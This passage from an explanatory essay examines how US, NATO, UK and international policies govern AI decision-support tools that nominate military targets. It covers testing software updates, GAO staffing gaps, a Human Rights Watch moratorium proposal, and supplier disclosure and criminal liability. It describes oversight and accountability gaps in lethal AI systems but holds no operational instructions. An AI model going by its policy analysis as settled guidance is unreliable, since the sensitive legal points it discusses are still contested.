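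Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous if it engages only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The directive is much less clear about a program that gives the operator a list to select from. Just Security finds the same uncertainty about AI agents that would propose courses of action to commanders. A missile could therefore pass every test in the directive even if nobody had applied those tests to the software that recommended its target.

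In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. No revised version appears to have been public by late October, so outsiders can't tell what has changed or whether the directive now covers decision support. The Pentagon may have finished the update without announcing it, as it did with its April targeting doctrine.

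The memorandum covers decision support because it applies to all AI that national security agencies adopt. These agencies must test their systems and ensure that they are reliable, robust and controllable. Trump also gave officials 120 days to prepare standard testing methods and a training curriculum. Both could help a commander, if her staff are allowed to see the testing methods. But the memorandum's section on accountability concerns Americans' free speech, privacy and civil liberties. The memorandum mentions civilians near a target only in its introduction, as people AI can help protect.

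Members of Congress have proposed closing the gap in the directive. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* describes a House proposal for guidelines on AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, including target development and weaponeering. The Senate's draft would bar the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment, but it doesn't specify what that judgment would involve, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The researcher Tsotniashvili told Small Wars Journal (2026) that turning Directive 3000.09 into law would not be enough to make oversight "meaningful rather than ceremonial".

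Other policies cover decision support more clearly but contain less detail. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. They agree to take "appropriate care" when they develop and use military AI, to test it for well-defined uses throughout its life, and to train users to understand its limits and avoid automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding and does not define "appropriate care". NATO's six principles, which its members adopted in 2021, also call for defined uses and lifelong testing, and they require that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The British Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive on dependable AI turns similar principles into internal rules and makes named senior officers responsible for them.

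| Policy | Does it cover decision support? | Most useful part for a commander | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 version | Not clearly; it covers weapons | Realistic testing of the weapon | Testing of software that proposes targets |
| US presidential memorandum, 2026 | Yes | Testing and training for all national security AI | The standards a targeting tool must meet |
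| Political Declaration, 2023 | Yes | Training against automation bias | The meaning of "appropriate care" |
| British directive, 2024 | Yes | Named officers who answer for AI | How long a reviewer needs for each target |
| NATO principles, 2021 | Yes | Defined uses and a way to switch the tool off | Nearly all details, which members must supply |

None of these policies sets a maximum error rate for target nominations, and a single limit would suit few situations. A ministry could still require every tool to have a measured error rate for each permitted use, which would be more useful to a commander than a further general commitment to appropriate care.

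Policies also need people to carry them out. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on six projects had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and officials on three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage.

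The GAO's findings on staffing are harder to dismiss. Military Times reports that the Pentagon's responsible-AI office had filled 3 of its 10 authorised posts by February 2026, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete in April. A council meant to coordinate this work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. In a separate report, the GAO says the Pentagon's operational test office has lost a significant number of civilian staff, including people who assess individual weapons, and warns that the office will struggle to oversee testing if these staffing limits continue.

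### The June 2026 exchanges in Geneva

In resolution 80/58, the UN General Assembly provided for informal exchanges on military AI, which took place in Geneva in June 2026. These can't create binding rules, but they can influence what states negotiate later. In 2025, the ICRC told the UN Secretary-General that existing law should be the starting point. In its briefing for Geneva, Human Rights Watch argued that states should also identify where they need new law. It complained that earlier declarations use "responsibility" so abstractly that they may obscure duties states already have.

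Human Rights Watch mainly asked states for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". States would lift it only after taking steps such as excluding unreliable data and data gathered in violation of human rights, keeping the speed and scale of operations within what users can mentally handle, and requiring systems to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. In the meantime, it asked states to disclose how their forces use AI and how this affects civilians. It also asked them to develop common practices for testing, auditing and reviewing attacks, and to give victims a way to obtain redress.

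The case for a moratorium is strongest for a tool like the one the officers in Gaza described, if staff use its score to attack people without looking at the evidence. It is weaker for a program that searches an approved file for residents whom analysts have missed. The phrase "the basis for targeting decisions" does not clearly separate these uses, and a ban on both could lead to more deaths. Human Rights Watch asks states to focus on the uses of greatest humanitarian concern, so states could start with tools that mark people or buildings for attack.

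### Can testing keep pace with updates?

A serious objection is that the software may change faster than anyone can test it. If a full test takes six weeks and the supplier issues an update every two, the results will apply to a version three updates old. An enemy may also change its decoys between updates. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that even a policy on this technology can be out of date within six months.

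Human Rights Watch accepts that simulations and field tests can give only a partial picture of how an AI system behaves, but concludes that if testing can't keep pace, the attacker lacks information that IHL presupposes and should not use the system to direct attacks. Withdrawing a faulty tool later doesn't help the people it has already harmed. Those who want faster adoption could correctly reply that human analysts also make mistakes that kill people, but they need testing to show that the new tool makes fewer.

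Armies can check each update to a tool without repeating every test. They can keep the last tested version in use until the next one passes, and they can run a fixed set of test images through every update in a few hours. The Pentagon has moved in this direction for software in general. Under an instruction that took effect in September 2026, it will connect operational evaluations to its automated system for delivering software, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* adds that teams using AI to write or test software must record the models, versions and significant datasets involved. Targeting tools need the same sort of record.

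These methods have limits. An old version may miss a new type of launcher, or contain a security fault that the army needs to fix at once. A fixed set of images shows only whether the model still handles familiar cases, and the supplier can improve the score by training on those images. The army should therefore keep part of the set secret and regularly add examples from the field.

The army can also run a new version without acting on its flags, which analysts later compare with what they have learned from other sources. This tests the tool under real conditions without exposing anyone to its mistakes, though it takes up analysts' time. If the army needs an update before testing is finished, it can use the new version only to decide where to send patrols or drones for another look.

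### What must suppliers disclose, and can they be liable?

A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for using an AI tool lawfully rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This is true but incomplete, because a commander can't allow for a fault that the supplier knows about and doesn't disclose. At a minimum, the supplier should tell the army what data it used to train the model and how old they are, which cases the model handles badly, what each score means, and what each update changes. It should also state which checks the tool doesn't make. If some of this is a trade secret, the supplier can disclose it to military testers in confidence. The testers should measure error rates themselves, because the supplier has an interest in reporting low ones.

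Suppliers must keep disclosing information about the tool after they deliver it. In *The military AI industry’s involvement in armed conflict* (2026), published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Laura Bruun and Marta Bo expect many AI products to need constant monitoring and updates from suppliers during use. They also say that armed forces without enough technical knowledge may have to rely on the supplier's advice. The commander may then depend on the supplier both for the tool and for the judgement that it works.

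The presidential memorandum gives suppliers a useful duty but may also discourage them from reporting faults. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval, which should prevent a tool from changing without warning. But it also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, unless the agency grants a waiver. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), interprets this as aimed at AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. A warning that a model can't reliably tell fighters from civilians isn't such a limit, but a company worried about losing its contract might still soften it. The contract should therefore require the company to report known faults and protect it when it does.

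The philosopher Jovana Davidovic told Small Wars Journal that developers bear responsibility for the actions of any AI system they create, and that their decisions matter more as the system becomes more autonomous. Her point also applies to decision support, because developers may have chosen the features and the default threshold.

Moral responsibility of this kind rarely leads to legal liability. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* protects military contractors from many claims over defective designs if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers known to the supplier but not to the government. The last condition gives companies a good reason to disclose faults. Foreign civilians are even less likely to succeed. Families of passengers killed on Iran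 Air Flight 655 sued the United States and companies that had helped build the *Vincennes*' Aegis system, and a federal appeals court rejected their claims in 1992.

Suppliers may also expose their own staff to attack. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. An employee who fixes a login problem from an office abroad is probably not taking a direct part, but one who sits in a headquarters and adjusts the target list for that night's strikes may be. The second employee may also count as someone who plans an attack, and so have the duties in Article 57. Bruun and Bo note in the SIPRI backgrounder that Iran struck Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates in 2026, although the centres also provided many civilian services.

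Lawyers are now debating whether providers of targeting systems could also be criminally liable, and *Contemporary accomplices* (ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, 2026) addresses this question. The International Criminal Court can try only individuals, so prosecutors would have to charge an executive or an engineer, not the company. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, a person who assists a crime is liable only if they do so "for the purpose of facilitating" it, and a supplier's purpose is usually to make money. Article 25 also covers people who intentionally contribute to a crime by a group with a common purpose, and they can be liable if they knew the group intended to commit the crime.

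Knowledge was also decisive in 1946, when a British military court in Hamburg convicted Bruno Tesch, whose firm had supplied poison gas to Auschwitz, because he knew the SS was using it to kill people. An engineer who sells a vehicle-recognition model that later mistakes a harvester for a launcher is in a very different position from Tesch, but one who keeps refining a target list after learning that the army is using it to deliberately attack civilians is much closer.
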